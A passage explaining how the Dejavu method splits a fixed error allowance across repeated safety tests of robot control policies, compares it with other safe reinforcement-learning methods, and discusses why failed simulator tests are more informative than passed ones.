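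Repeated testing would normally make a false pass increasingly likely. Dejavu avoids this by dividing a fixed error allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half the allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the total never exceeds the allowance. The experiments used an allowance of 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was already unsafe, so the probability that any installed policy ever exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

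Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three tasks, including PointGoal1, with 20 seeds each. They made the training simulators deliberately too optimistic:

- CPO, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often installed policies that exceeded the limit.
- An older method that also tests candidates first stayed safe but hardly improved.
- SPiDR stayed safe with less reward than Dejavu, and needed its penalty tuned for each target environment.
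- Dejavu stayed within its error allowance and earned the most reward of the three safe methods.

The target environments were also simulators, so this experiment supports the statistics but does not test the method on a physical machine. The data budget on PointGoal1 was ten million steps, which a real robot would need almost 12 days of continuous driving to collect at a tenth of a second per step.

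The guarantee also assumes independent episodes, unchanging dynamics and a known maximum for the weights. If a weight exceeds that maximum, Dejavu clips it, which can make the candidate look safer than it is. Hospital use would be harder still, because nobody knows the exact probabilities behind physicians' choices.

A policy with a passing bound can move to supervised trials, at low speed and with someone ready to stop the robot. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, prepares for this stage by training a recovery policy and a predictive model offline, before the task policy continues to learn on the real robot. This further learning changes the policy, so earlier test results no longer describe it. According to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), naive fine-tuning on a real robot can even make a policy lose what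 it learned in simulation. To keep the verdict valid, an operator has to freeze the policy or test each new version.

### Why failing counts for more than passing

Simulators are still necessary, because finding out on a real floor that a policy enters a hazard zone in 5% of its episodes requires letting it enter that zone.

A failed simulator test can also be much more informative than a passed one. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate policies are safe when deployed. The simulator passes 27 of them, but because it is too optimistic, it also passes 28 of the 70 unsafe ones. Of the 55 policies that pass, 49% are safe, compared with only 7% of the 45 that fail. The operator can reasonably discard the failures, but about half of the remaining policies are still unsafe.

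A simulator that is harsher than the real world can make a policy look worse than it would be in deployment. For example, if the other ships in a test are replayed from recordings and never give way, a policy can fail in an encounter where a real captain would have turned aside.
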